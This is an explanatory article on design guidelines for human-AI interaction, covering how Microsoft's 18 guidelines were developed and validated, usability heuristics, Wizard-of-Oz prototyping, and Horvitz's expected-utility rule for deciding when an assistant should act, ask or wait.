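# Design Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction and Their Limits for Complex AI Systems

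## Why AI products needed design guidance of their own

Design guidelines for human-AI interaction are short rules for how a product that contains artificial intelligence (AI) should behave towards its users. Microsoft published a set of 18 in 2019, and Google and Apple have published their own guidance. All of it builds on interaction design, a profession that had settled on general rules for usable software long before most software contained AI. Two of those rules, that a product should behave consistently and that it should prevent errors, proved hard to follow in products that contain AI.

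### What interaction designers do

An interaction designer decides how a product works for the people using it, such as the order of the steps in booking a ticket, the wording on the buttons, and how to recover from a mistake. Many designers do this as part of a broader role in user experience, or UX. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (Subramonyam, Im and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual division of labour in software companies, where UX staff work with users to define what the system has to do and engineers then write the code.

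The British Design Council's *Framework for Innovation* splits design work into four stages: discover, define, develop and deliver. Suppose a clinic loses many hours to missed appointments. The designers first spend time with patients and receptionists, and perhaps learn that patients remember their appointments but cannot get through by telephone to move them. They then define the problem as the difficulty of rescheduling, which more reminders would not solve. Next, they sketch several solutions, test the promising ones on a small scale, and improve and release what works. Teams rarely go through the stages in strict order, because testing an early idea often teaches them something about the problem that sends them back to the beginning. They also keep making changes after release. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (2013) describes a similar cycle of observation, idea generation, prototyping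 and testing in *The Design of Everyday Things*.

Designers rely on prototypes, inexpensive early versions of a product, to test ideas before anyone builds the real thing. For an ordinary app, the prototype can be a stack of paper screens. The test user presses a drawn button, and the designer puts down the next sheet. This works because the designer knows which sheet comes next. Paper works badly for a product that responds to speech, because no stack of sheets covers everything a person might say. For such products, designers use Wizard-of-Oz testing, in which the user talks to what appears to be a working system while a hidden person, the "wizard", types the replies.

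In *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2024) trace the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person (the "wizard") simulates the technology, to a 1971 test of a self-service airline ticket kiosk. The name dates from 1983, when Kelley simulated a calendar that users could operate in everyday language. The method saves a great deal of engineering, but nine of the 20 researchers and designers interviewed for the paper complained of delays while the wizard worked, and seven complained of the effort of keeping the wizard hidden. Interviewees also found it hard to imitate the mistakes that the finished technology would make.

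In *Two Case Studies of Experience Prototyping Machine Learning Systems in the Wild*, Yang (2019) tested writing assistance in a text editor by having five people, called wizards, simulate the system. One wrote a reply on the right topic, a second worked on its fluency, a third made it cohere with the user's own text, a fourth added specialist knowledge and a fifth supplied random words. A program merged their contributions, and the team could change each wizard's weight to produce different kinds and degrees of error. Yang estimates that simulation saved months or even years of building, though five people is a lot for an early prototype.

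### General usability rules and heuristic evaluation

Designers also judge products against rules. In the 1980s, collections of usability guidelines ran to about a thousand entries, which developers found intimidating. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) used nine, including "Be consistent", "Provide feedback" and "Prevent errors". In a heuristic evaluation, a few evaluators go through an interface and note every place where it breaks a rule on the list. The method is quick and cheap because it needs no test users.

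People apply the nine rules poorly, even though the rules look obvious. Nielsen and Molich gave four interfaces to evaluators who were not usability experts and compared their reports with lists of known problems. Thirty-seven computer science students, working from printed screens of a Danish online information service, found on average 51% of its 52 problems. Seventy-seven readers of a computer magazine examined a one-page specification and found 38% of its 30 problems, and one of them found none. Another 34 students dialled two telephone information lines and found 26% of the problems in the first and 20% in the second. The telephone lines were especially hard to judge because each message was gone once the caller had heard it. But the evaluators missed different problems, so pooling the reports of three to five people worked rather well.

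One fault on those telephone lines shows why the consistency rule exists. On the first line, run by a savings institution, the square key (the pound or hash key) ended a command. On the second, which gave bus routes in Copenhagen, it returned the caller to the main menu. A customer who had learned one system would make mistakes on the other, and either company could have fixed this by reassigning a key.

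Nielsen's list of ten usability heuristics has not changed since 1994, according to his *The 10 Usability Heuristics Reimagined* (2023). The fourth heuristic is consistency. According to Nielsen Norman Group's *Jakob's Ten Usability Heuristics*, a product should not leave people guessing whether two differently named commands, for example, do the same job. The fifth is error prevention, which holds that good error messages help but preventing the problem is better. Nielsen Norman Group's *Error Prevention* gives the examples of a booking calendar that greys out unavailable dates and an airline page where customers review their flight details before paying. In *Gestural Interfaces* (2010), Norman and Nielsen added reliability to a list of principles that they considered independent of any technology, writing that "Operations should work. Period" and that "events should not happen randomly."

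### How AI breaks two of the rules

Most AI in current products uses machine learning, so its behaviour comes from patterns in example data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A classifier sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, as a spam filter sorts email into spam and not spam. A false positive is a detection of something that is not there, such as when the filter moves a genuine invoice to the spam folder. A false negative is a miss, such as when a scam message reaches the inbox. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other artefacts, such as a letter of complaint drafted by a chatbot. An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools. A coding agent, for example, may search a program's files for the cause of a fault, edit the code and run the tests.

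*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld et al., 2019), which introduced Microsoft's 18 rules, uses the term "AI-infused system" for a product with AI features that the user interacts with directly. Such systems can violate established design rules, and the paper's first example is consistency. A phone keyboard may suggest different words after the same few letters from one day to the next because the company has updated the language model behind it. Two people who type the same query into a search engine may get different results because the engine adapts to each of them. A feature that relies on a camera or microphone may react differently when the light or background noise changes, even if the user hasn't noticed the change.

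Conventional products also break the consistency rule, often badly. Norman and Nielsen complained that swiping across an unopened message in Apple's mail program brought up an offer to delete it, while the same swipe on the opened message did nothing. Somebody had chosen that behaviour and could have chosen differently, whereas the keyboard's new suggestion came from a model update, and no designer could have listed beforehand every word that would change. People also want some of this variation, since a search engine that ignored their location would be more consistent but less useful. Enforcing the old rule more strictly is therefore not enough, and designers also have to judge how much change users will accept and how to warn them of it. Heuristic evaluation becomes less straightforward too, because pooling five people's reports makes most sense if all five examined the same interface,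 and with a personalised product they may not have.

The error prevention heuristic was written with users' errors in mind, but AI products also make errors of their own. Nielsen Norman Group divides users' errors into slips, which come from inattention, and mistakes, which come from a mismatch between the design and the user's mental model, or understanding of what the system does and why. Greying out unavailable dates guards against both. A spam filter's false positive is the product's error, and it happens even when the user does everything right.

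Developers cannot tune such errors away either. A spam filter typically gives each message a score and moves everything above a cut-off to the spam folder. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 messages are spam. A low cut-off catches 190 of them but also removes 8 genuine messages, making 18 errors in total. A higher cut-off removes only 1 genuine message but catches only 170 of the spam, making 31 errors. Many people would still prefer the higher cut-off, because losing a job offer is worse than seeing twenty extra advertisements. A better model can reduce both kinds of error, but unless it separates spam from genuine messages perfectly, somebody still has to choose which error to have more of, and the right choice depends on how much each one harms the user. Jansen and Colombo (2022) similarly point out in *Wizard of Errors* that 80% accuracy may be enough for film recommendations but unacceptable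 in a tool that examines photographs for skin conditions.

Errors of this kind also complicate Wizard-of-Oz testing. Jansen and Colombo argue that a simulation without them can misrepresent the product, and they cite a finding that only 3.7% of such studies in human-robot interaction included deliberate errors. They built a tool to help wizards make errors and tried it with ten design students, all of whom had used machine learning in a project. Each student played the role of the image recognition system in a smart kitchen worktop. A video showed 12 ingredients one after another, and the student labelled each correctly or incorrectly to reach a target accuracy, first 50% and then 70%.

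The students came fairly close to the targets, with averages of 59% and 69%, but they made the errors that a person would make. They mostly confused similar ingredients, such as mistaking salt for sugar, and hardly ever gave an absurd answer such as a carrot. They mislabelled or failed to label coconut oil, which one student said they had never used, 85% of the time, compared with 32% for the other ingredients. Another student found it "a bit weird" to pretend not to recognise something obvious. The experiment had only ten students and no trained model labelling the same video for comparison, so how much their errors differ from a machine's remains unknown. Still, the result makes it plausible that designers who have not watched a particular model fail will prepare for the wrong failures.

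For related reasons, it is harder to divide work between designers and engineers on AI products. According to *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, AI systems can keep learning after release, and their output can vary in ways that make it hard to match the interface to users' expectations. A designer who hands engineers a finished specification may therefore be asking for behaviour they cannot guarantee.

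### Rules for the product and documents about the model

Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, the announcement accompanying its 18 rules, names the new concerns for designers: how often the AI fails, how its behaviour changes as it learns, and how far people can understand and control it. Published interaction guidelines and model cards both bear on these concerns. An interaction guideline is a short rule for how an AI product should behave towards its user, such as the first of Microsoft's 18, "Make clear what the system can do." Designers can check a product against such a rule by using the product, much as they can with Nielsen's heuristics. A model card is a short structured document in which the developer of the underlying model states the model's intended uses, tested performance and limits. For major models, developers often publish a longer system card covering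 capabilities, risks and safeguards.

An interaction guideline would call for an easy way to recover a genuine message that the spam filter has put in the spam folder. A model card could record how often the filter misfiles genuine messages and which languages the developer tested it on. A designer can use both, because where to put the recovery button depends partly on how often people will need it.

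Microsoft's researchers offered general rules that designers could apply immediately to many kinds of AI product. Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues (2020) instead asked what makes AI distinctively hard to design with, in *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*. In the dissertation *Profiling Artificial Intelligence as a Material for User Experience Design* (2020), Yang argues that answering this question is a critical first step, and that existing methods work far better for simple classifiers than for systems that keep learning and produce complex output.

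## How Microsoft's 18 guidelines were made and what they ask

Before 2019, advice on designing AI products was plentiful but hard to find. Researchers had been publishing it for more than 20 years in fields as separate as recommender systems, robotics and information retrieval, often as a remark near the end of a paper about something else. One study of voice assistants, for example, suggested setting realistic expectations only in its discussion section, where a designer looking for guidelines would probably miss it. Amershi and colleagues from Microsoft Research, the Office product group and the company's advisory committee on responsible AI set out to gather this advice, cut it down to a usable list and test the list on real products. Eight of the 18 guidelines correspond to principles that team member Eric Horvitz published in 1999.

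### From 168 recommendations to 18 rules

Amershi and colleagues began with guidelines from inside Microsoft and from other companies. They grouped these into themes, checked a sample of AI products against the themes, and compared the themes with customer reviews and bug reports. They then added recommendations from recent articles and scholarly papers, for a total of 168. The team warned that the list might still be incomplete, because much useful advice doesn't contain words like "guideline" that a search would catch.

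Three team members sorted the 168 recommendations into 35 concepts, and the team then deleted 15. Some, such as "build trust", were too vague to design for directly. Others, such as "display output effectively", were good advice for any software. The team also cut ideas that fitted only one kind of AI product, such as "establish that the bot is not human". Microsoft had published separate guidelines for chatbots in November 2018. Chatbots are now among the most widely used AI products, so the rule about bots seems less like a special case than it did then.

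The team tested the remaining 20 rules internally. Eleven members chose 13 AI products or features, including email filters, a navigation system and a social network's news feed. They spent an hour looking for applications, where a product followed a rule, and violations, where it broke one. An ordinary heuristic evaluation covers only violations, but the team also looked for applications because it wanted to find faults in the rules themselves. A rule needed revision if nobody could find an example of it or if two people read it differently. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports the same kind of inspection, applied to nine AI agents and 14 principles.

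The inspection led the team to merge some rules, drop others, and split others. "Fallback to a human where appropriate" became part of Guideline 10 because it is one way of doing less when the AI is uncertain. The team dropped two rules about how a model learns because nobody found an example of either. They split "allow efficient invocation, correction, and dismissal" into three rules because an evaluator could not give a clear verdict on a product that made correction easy but dismissal hard.

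For the same reason, the team decided that no guideline should contain a conjunction. Each guideline should also start with a verb, be about three to ten words long, and come with a one-sentence explanation. The published list doesn't quite follow these rules. Guideline 2 has 12 words, and Guideline 14, "Update and adapt cautiously", contains a conjunction.

### The 18 guidelines

The team arranged the rules by the point at which they matter to the user.

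| When | Guideline | What the product should do |
|---|---|---|
| Initially | 1. Make clear what the system can do | Show users which tasks the AI can handle |
| Initially | 2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | Show how often users should expect mistakes |
| During interaction | 3. Time services based on context | Act or interrupt at a moment that suits what the user is doing |
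| During interaction | 4. Show contextually relevant information | Present what matters for the user's present task and surroundings |
| During interaction | 5. Match relevant social norms | Behave as people in the user's culture and situation would expect |
| During interaction | 6. Mitigate social biases | Avoid words and behaviour that strengthen unfair stereotypes |
| When wrong | 7. Support efficient invocation | Let users call up the AI easily when they need it |
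| When wrong | 8. Support efficient dismissal | Let users easily ignore or get rid of help they don't want |
| When wrong | 9. Support efficient correction | Let users easily edit or undo a wrong result |
| When wrong | 10. Scope services when in doubt | Ask the user, or do less, when the user's goal is unclear |
| When wrong | 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | Offer an explanation of what the AI has just done |
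| Over time | 12. Remember recent interactions | Let users refer back to what they did a moment ago |
| Over time | 13. Learn from user behavior | Adapt to the user's habits |
| Over time | 14. Update and adapt cautiously | Keep changes from disrupting the user |
| Over time | 15. Encourage granular feedback | Let users react to individual results as they go along |
| Over time | 16. Convey the consequences of user actions | Show at once how an action will affect what the AI does later |
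| Over time | 17. Provide global controls | Offer settings for what the AI monitors and how it behaves overall |
| Over time | 18. Notify users about changes | Announce new or altered abilities |

The "when wrong" group covers more than wrong answers. An AI feature can also fail to start when the user wants it, which Guideline 7 helps with, or start when the user doesn't, which Guideline 8 helps with. All five guidelines in the group are meant to make errors less disruptive, on the assumption that errors will happen. Guidelines 14 and 18 are similarly based on the assumption that an AI product will not stay the same, so designers should keep changes small and warn users about them.

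### How products follow and break the rules

For the third phase, Amershi and colleagues took the top ten entries in each of 13 rankings of popular apps, software and websites in the United States. They removed games, offensive products and anything without a prominent AI feature, and sorted the rest into ten categories: online shops, navigation, music recommendation, activity trackers, autocomplete, social networks, email, voice assistants, photo organisers and web search. They then chose two products from each category based on market share. Two of the 20 products were Microsoft's, but none are named in the paper.

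The evaluators were 49 people with at least a year's experience working in or studying human-computer interaction. Most worked at one large software company, and 11 were interns from various universities. Each examined one AI feature of a product they already knew. They received examples of each rule being applied and violated, then had a week to complete a form that the team expected to take about an hour. For each rule, they either marked "does not apply" or described their own examples and rated each example on a five-point scale from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied".

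Their examples make the shorter rules easier to understand. One music service followed Guideline 2 by introducing its recommendations with "we think you'll like", so listeners know the choice is a guess. A navigation app broke the same rule by giving arrival times with no indication of their accuracy, and it never told users afterwards how close the prediction had been. Microsoft's *HAX Design Library*, a later online collection of ways to apply the 18 rules, suggests matching the precision of a number to the system's performance. For the navigation app, that might mean showing "25 to 35 minutes" instead of "29 minutes".

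Guideline 9 is about making it easy for users to correct the system's mistakes. When one navigation app recorded the wrong parking spot, the user could drag the car to the right place on the map. An activity tracker, by contrast, let its user delete an entry with the wrong step count but not change the number.

Guideline 10, "Scope services when in doubt", is probably the hardest to follow without an example. Here, "scope" means "narrow". An autocomplete feature did this by offering three or four words to choose from instead of inserting one. Microsoft's *Scope services when in doubt* (2021) describes a voice assistant that is unsure whom to call and asks, "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?" The question takes a second and could prevent an embarrassing call to the wrong Bill. A navigation app broke the guideline when it could not find a particular restaurant. According to the evaluator, it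 did not recognise that the user was looking for food or suggest other restaurants nearby.

The two navigation apps differed on Guideline 11. One briefly explained its choice by labelling it the fastest route. The other always called its suggestion the "best route" without giving the criteria. On Guideline 17, a photo organiser let people decide whether it could use their location history to group pictures by place, while an email service only let them turn its entire filtering feature on or off.

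One online shop broke Guidelines 4 and 14 in opposite ways. An evaluator looking for paper towels kept seeing tennis balls, which they had already bought, so the shop had been too slow to respond to the new task. Another evaluator, who had viewed many tennis balls, clicked on a single camera and found it "really jarring" when all the recommendations changed to electronic devices. Both complaints are reasonable, but fixing one problem could easily make the other worse. The guidelines cover both kinds of failure, but the shop's designers must decide how many clicks should count as a change of interest.

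### What the evaluators found

After cleaning the responses, Amershi and colleagues had 785 examples from popular products: 313 applications of the guidelines, 277 violations, 89 neutral cases at the midpoint of the scale, and 106 judgements that a guideline did not apply. These counts don't measure how often the products broke the guidelines, because the evaluators were looking for both applications and violations, and the team removed 55 duplicates.

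The cleaning also cut the number of "does not apply" answers from about 200 to 106. The team counted 20 of them as violations because the feature was plainly missing, and removed another 73 because the evaluator meant only that they could not find an example. These changes were reasonable. One evaluator had written that the rule probably did apply, "however I can't think of a way to show it." But the 73 removed answers are still useful because they show how often an experienced practitioner looked at a product and could not tell whether it followed a rule.

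The paper reports examples for 178 of the 180 possible pairings of a guideline with a product category, which is strong coverage for a list meant to be general. It found no example of Guideline 10 in the social networks or of Guideline 14 in the activity trackers, though it also claims that every guideline appeared in every category.

Products did best on Guidelines 1, 4 and 12. Designers already had reliable techniques for these, such as using a phone's location to show nearby cinema times or keeping a list of recent destinations. Guidelines 2, 11 and 17 were relevant almost everywhere, but products often broke them by not showing how reliable they were or why they had done something, and by giving users little overall control.

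Guideline 11, on explanations, was among the guidelines with the most violations and the fewest "does not apply" ratings. Evaluators could imagine an explanation being useful in most products but often could not get one. Some found no explanation, and others found a poor one, such as an email service's list of factors with no indication of which mattered most. But designers can have good reasons to leave an explanation out. A search engine that explained its ranking in detail would help website owners manipulate it, and the team cites earlier research suggesting that explanations may matter less for low-stakes decisions, such as which song to play. The number of violations is therefore a poor basis for deciding which guideline a product team should tackle first.

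Guidelines 3, 5 and 6 drew the most "does not apply" answers. Guideline 3 is about timing, and a product that acts only on request has few chances to interrupt at a bad moment. The answers for Guidelines 5 and 6, on social norms and biases, are more worrying because evaluators also rated these guidelines the least clear and contradicted one another about the same products. One wrote that a navigation app could not be biased "unless users are biased against fastest route". Another pointed out that walkers could not set their own speed, so the app treated everyone as healthy. One evaluator saw no bias for a voice assistant to reinforce, while another objected that its default female voice fitted a stereotype of secretaries.

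Several evaluators said they found it hard to imagine social norms other than their own. Amershi and colleagues conclude that evaluating products against these two rules may require a diverse group of evaluators or special training. Pooling several people's reports, the usual remedy, also helps less here. Five evaluators with similar backgrounds may all miss the same bias, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that there is none.

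Guidelines 10 and 14 were hard to evaluate in a short time. One evaluator said that judging Guideline 10 would require using the product for a long time and perhaps some guidance on its inner workings. Another said that Guideline 14 was difficult to assess in a single session. In an hour, an evaluator can see whether an online shop replaces its recommendations after one click, but not how a model update next month will change them.

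Evaluators also confused one guideline with another in 56 cases. Eight of these involved Guidelines 1 and 11, and seven involved Guidelines 12 and 13. Guideline 12 originally read "Maintain working memory", and people took "memory" to mean something that builds up over months. The team changed it to "Remember recent interactions" and reworded eight other guidelines.

In the fourth phase, 11 experienced practitioners from the same company compared the old and new versions of the guidelines. They preferred the new wording for every guideline except Guideline 15, which had changed from "Encourage feedback" to "Encourage granular feedback". The team kept the new version anyway, because nine of the 11 found it easy to distinguish from Guideline 17.

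Five of the 11 still had trouble telling Guideline 1 from Guideline 2, even though the team had worded them in parallel to show the difference. Telling users that a photo organiser recognises dogs satisfies Guideline 1, but Guideline 2 calls for telling them how often it mistakes a cat for a dog. A designer who confuses the two could easily write a good introduction to the product's abilities and think it satisfied both. This confusion is worrying because products mostly followed Guideline 1 but often broke Guideline 2.

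### The filter for rules that show in the interface

The team wanted people to be able to check every rule by looking at the product's interface. They therefore replaced the vague "set appropriate expectations" with Guidelines 1 and 2 and left some sensible advice off the list.

Amershi and colleagues dropped two rules after the 11-person inspection. The first was "explore vs. exploit in moderation". A music service exploits what it knows when it plays songs similar to those a listener already likes, and explores when it plays something different to learn more about their taste. Too much exploring is irritating, but with too little, the service never learns that the listener likes jazz. A listener who hears an odd song cannot tell whether the service is experimenting or has guessed badly. The second rule was to "be especially conservative in the beginning", before the system knows much about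 the user. Amershi and colleagues considered both rules important for building the model, but too difficult to observe or design for in an interface. For the same reason, they left out Horvitz's principle of weighing the costs and benefits of an action under uncertainty.

The filter is practical because it lets designers inspect a competitor's product, or their own company's, without seeing the code or asking an engineer for data. It separates design from engineering less neatly, because several of the surviving rules also depend on the model. Following them takes more than changing buttons or wording. Microsoft advises developers to follow Guideline 10 by building an AI that can calculate its own uncertainty. Microsoft's *Update and adapt cautiously* (2021) tells teams to check that a new model does not introduce errors in tasks the old one handled well.

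Microsoft's *The HAX Toolkit story* reports that when product teams began using the guidelines, they found that the guidelines affected every part of an AI system, including what data to collect and how to train the models. Teams saved money when people from all disciplines planned for the guidelines together early on. So although the filter selected guidelines whose violations are visible in the interface, fixing a violation may require changes to other parts of the system.

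Even visible behaviour can mislead an evaluator. If an assistant asks which Bill to call, an evaluator can record an application of Guideline 10, but they could record the same for an assistant that asked this before every call. Evidence for Guideline 13, on learning from behaviour, was sometimes speculative. One evaluator credited an email service with learning from reply length and reading time, but began the account with "My guess is". An inspection can establish that a product behaves as if it were following such a rule, but someone would need to test it over a longer period or examine the model to find out whether it does.

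### What the validation covers, and the stated limits

The four phases provide good evidence that the rules are relevant to many products and that practitioners can understand most of them. Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023), two of whom had worked on the earlier validation, describe it in much the same terms in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*. However, the evidence slightly overstates the rules' relevance, because evaluators started with an example of each rule, were told to look for more, and could earn up to $70 instead of $50 by supplying screenshots. People in that position will find examples of most sensible rules, so the coverage of nearly every category is less impressive than the differences between the rules, such as the frequent violations of Guideline 11.

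The 2019 study did not test whether the guidelines benefit users. Li and colleagues describe two common ways to test a set of design guidelines. Researchers can check how well evaluators find usability problems using the new guidelines, often in comparison with Nielsen's ten heuristics. Or they can redesign a product to follow the guidelines and have people use both versions. The 2019 study did neither, so it cannot show that the 18 guidelines catch problems that Nielsen's heuristics would miss, or that people work faster, make fewer mistakes or trust a product more appropriately when it follows them. A violation in this study is a departure from a guideline, and nobody measured whether violations harmed users. Some individual guidelines have independent support, notably the one on explanations, and Li and colleagues later surveyed users about all 18.

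Amershi and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen generality over specialisation and that some rules did not directly suit products without a graphical interface. Voice assistants received the most "does not apply" answers and, along with activity trackers and photo organisers, produced the fewest applications and violations. Some rules would need adapting for voice. For example, a screen can show four possible corrections at once, and the user can ignore them all, but a voice assistant has to read them aloud while the user waits.

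The team also expected that semi-autonomous vehicles, robot-assisted surgery and financial systems might need their own guidelines. Much of the list assumes that users can notice and correct errors. That is reasonable for a wrong step count, but if a surgical robot had already cut in the wrong place, being able to correct it easily afterwards would do little to help the patient.

The guidelines can also conflict, as in the tennis ball example. In the team's own example, a complex model may learn very well from a user's behaviour (Guideline 13), but its complexity can make it hard to tell the user what effect a particular click will have (Guideline 16). For this reason Microsoft warns against treating the guidelines as a checklist and presents them as a way to start conversations between designers and engineers. A product that satisfied 15 of the 18 would not necessarily be better than one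 that satisfied 12.

The team acknowledged that the list only begins to address ethics. A system can match social norms and avoid stereotypes, as Guidelines 5 and 6 require, and still have serious effects on people's lives or livelihoods. A tool that ranked employees for redundancy could be polite, unbiased and easy to dismiss, and the decision to use it at all might still be wrong. Heuristic evaluation is poorly suited to finding such problems because the people harmed may never see the interface.

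The 2019 validation was also limited by its choice of products. Most of the 20 features it tested ranked, filtered, recommended or measured things, and the closest any came to writing was autocomplete on a phone. Microsoft still publishes the same 18 guidelines and now illustrates them with Copilot, Google Gemini and other products that can draft a document or hold a long conversation. These examples show that designers can find uses for the guidelines in generative products, but the validation did not test any such product.

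## Deciding when a system should act, ask or wait

Guideline 10 recommends narrowing a service when the system is in doubt, but doesn't specify how much doubt justifies this. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) had already provided a way to calculate that threshold. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the system can take the lead, so the designer has to decide when the system should act unasked, check first or leave the user alone.

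### LookOut

Interface researchers in the 1990s disagreed about whether software should act on people's behalf or give them better tools for acting themselves. Horvitz wanted to combine the two approaches and built LookOut, a program that ran on top of Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. The estimate came from a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

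LookOut did nothing if the probability that the user wanted help was low. If the probability was moderate, it asked whether the user wanted help, and if it was high, it opened the calendar and drafted an appointment for the user to edit. It interpreted dates relative to the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today.

Several features limited the harm from a wrong guess. If LookOut could not find a specific day and time, it showed the most relevant week. In one mode an animated character asked the questions, and if the user didn't reply, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The team also recorded how long several users read a message before turning to the calendar. People spent more time on longer messages, so LookOut waited longer before making an offer on those.

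Eight of Amershi and colleagues' guidelines match principles among Horvitz's 12. They did not list the pairs, but the wording makes them fairly easy to reconstruct. Horvitz's principles on timing, social manners, recent memory and continued learning resemble Guidelines 3, 5, 12 and 13, respectively. One principle, on directly starting and stopping the service, covers both Guidelines 7 and 8. Guideline 9 matches the principle on letting users refine results, and Guideline 10 matches the one on "doing less" under uncertainty.

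### The expected-utility rule

Horvitz's calculation comes from decision theory, which recommends the option with the highest expected utility. To find it, multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. With one possible action there are four results, because the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the system either acts or waits. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then:

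Expected value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

Expected value of waiting = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

Let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants it, which is u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted). Let H be the harm of acting when they don't, which is u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Acting has the higher expected value when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or in other words when:

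p > H / (H + B)

The probability threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of the harm from a wrong action to the benefit from a right one. If harm and benefit are equal, the system should act when the probability that the action is right is above 0.5. If the harm is three times the benefit, the threshold is 0.75.

Suppose an email proposes lunch on Friday. If the user wants an appointment, a draft is worth 1 and making the appointment by hand is worth 0.4. If the user doesn't want one, a draft is worth 0 and no draft is worth 1. H is then 1 − 0 = 1 and B is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the threshold is 1 / 1.6, or 0.625.

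Horvitz then added asking as a third option. Suppose a question takes time and attention worth 0.2 to the user, and they always answer truthfully. The system can then do the right thing, which is worth 1, so asking is worth 0.8 whether or not the user wants the appointment. Asking is better than waiting when p is above 0.33, and acting is better than asking when p is above 0.8. The last column of the table shows what changes if an unwanted action is worth −9, perhaps because the system sends the invitation to the user's whole department.

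| Probability that the user wants it | Wait | Ask | Act | Act, if a mistake is worth −9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −7.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −4.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

When the mistake is serious, the system should ask at every probability from 0.33 to 0.98 and act only above that. If the user can instead delete an unwanted draft with one tap, so that the mistake is worth 0.7, all three options are equally good at a probability of 0.33. The system should then wait below that point and act above it, without ever needing to ask.

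The values also change with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. A user in a hurry loses more if the system fails to help, which lowers it.

### Why the 2019 guidelines left the rule out

Amershi and colleagues left this rule off their list because it requires decisions "at the modeling layer". Someone inspecting LookOut could see that it had asked a question, but not the probability or the values that led it to ask. Amershi's team hoped that designers and model developers would work together on applying such principles. For example, a designer might show several options until the model became accurate enough to act on its own.

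The omission makes sense for an inspection list, but it leaves Guideline 10 without a way to measure doubt. Part of the rule could have appeared in an interface, as it did in LookOut, which let users enter how much they valued each result or just set the two thresholds for asking and acting.

Horvitz's paper explains the reasoning behind LookOut but reports no test of whether people were better off with it. More recent work on language-model assistants tests versions of the rule, and the results depend heavily on what goes into the calculation.

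### Whether the probabilities are right

The rule needs a calibrated probability, meaning that when the system's estimate is 0.8, the user wants the action about 80% of the time. Small errors in the estimate matter most when a wrong action does a lot of harm. In the example where a mistake is worth −9, a system that estimates 0.99 will act. If users want the action in only 90% of such cases, acting is worth 0 on average, while asking is worth 0.8.

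*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of the rule to assistants that follow a person's coding, writing or daily activities and offer help unasked. The system estimates how likely the person is to need help and how likely they are to accept it. Its threshold for acceptance has the same form as Horvitz's when need is certain, and rises as need becomes less likely. With the harm and benefit from the lunch example, the threshold would rise from 0.625 when need is certain to 0.77 when the probability of need is 0.5.

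On a language model without special training, this calculation did worse than a fixed threshold of 0.5. The fixed threshold caught 92% of the occasions for help, and about 28% of its offers were false alarms. The calculated threshold caught 72%, with 32% false alarms. Fu and colleagues attribute its worse performance to poorly calibrated probabilities. After they trained the model to estimate need and acceptance and then calibrated it, the system caught 99% of the occasions with 23% false alarms. Most of the improvement came from training, since the final calibration step only reduced false alarms from 25% to 23%. Three language models judged all these offers, though their majority verdict agreed with that of human volunteers on 89% of a sample of events.

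*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to assistants that have already received a request and must either act on it or ask for details. The assistant estimates how much an answer would improve its action, and asks only if the improvement exceeds the burden of the question. In the lunch example at a probability of 0.5, the best choice without asking is worth 0.7, and a truthful answer raises that to 1. The improvement is 0.3, so a question with a burden of 0.2 is justified.

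This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It did poorly when the penalty for asking questions was high. In a test combining animal guessing with diagnosis, it scored −0.96 at the highest penalty, while an assistant that never asked scored 0. With accurate estimates, the method should not do worse on average than never asking, because it can always choose not to ask. The loss suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Its probabilities were also less well calibrated for diagnoses than for animals, even though a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much.

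A fixed threshold avoids some of this calculation but still implies a judgement about harm and benefit. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a small separate model to decide when to offer help, much as LookOut used a classifier. The system calls the language model only when the small model's estimate reaches 0.5, which is the right threshold if an unwanted offer does as much harm as a wanted one does good.

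Without the small model, the language model Qwen3-8B caught 99% of the opportunities to help, but only 15% of its offers were appropriate. Adding the small model raised that share to 57%. Better timing explains only part of such gains, because the small model also selects the files and web pages relevant to the task. Across 14 language models, the whole system raised F1, a combined measure of missed opportunities and false alarms, by an average of 16.7 points. Choosing when to make an offer, instead of making one at every event, accounted for a gain of 3.2 points.

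### Who sets the values

Code completion is a simple case, because the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, explains its training with an example in which the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. Showing a suggestion then raises the average reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Horvitz's formula gives the same threshold, with a harm of 0.25 and a benefit of 0.75. According to Cursor, its new model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If so, programmers accept about as many suggestions as before and reject fewer.

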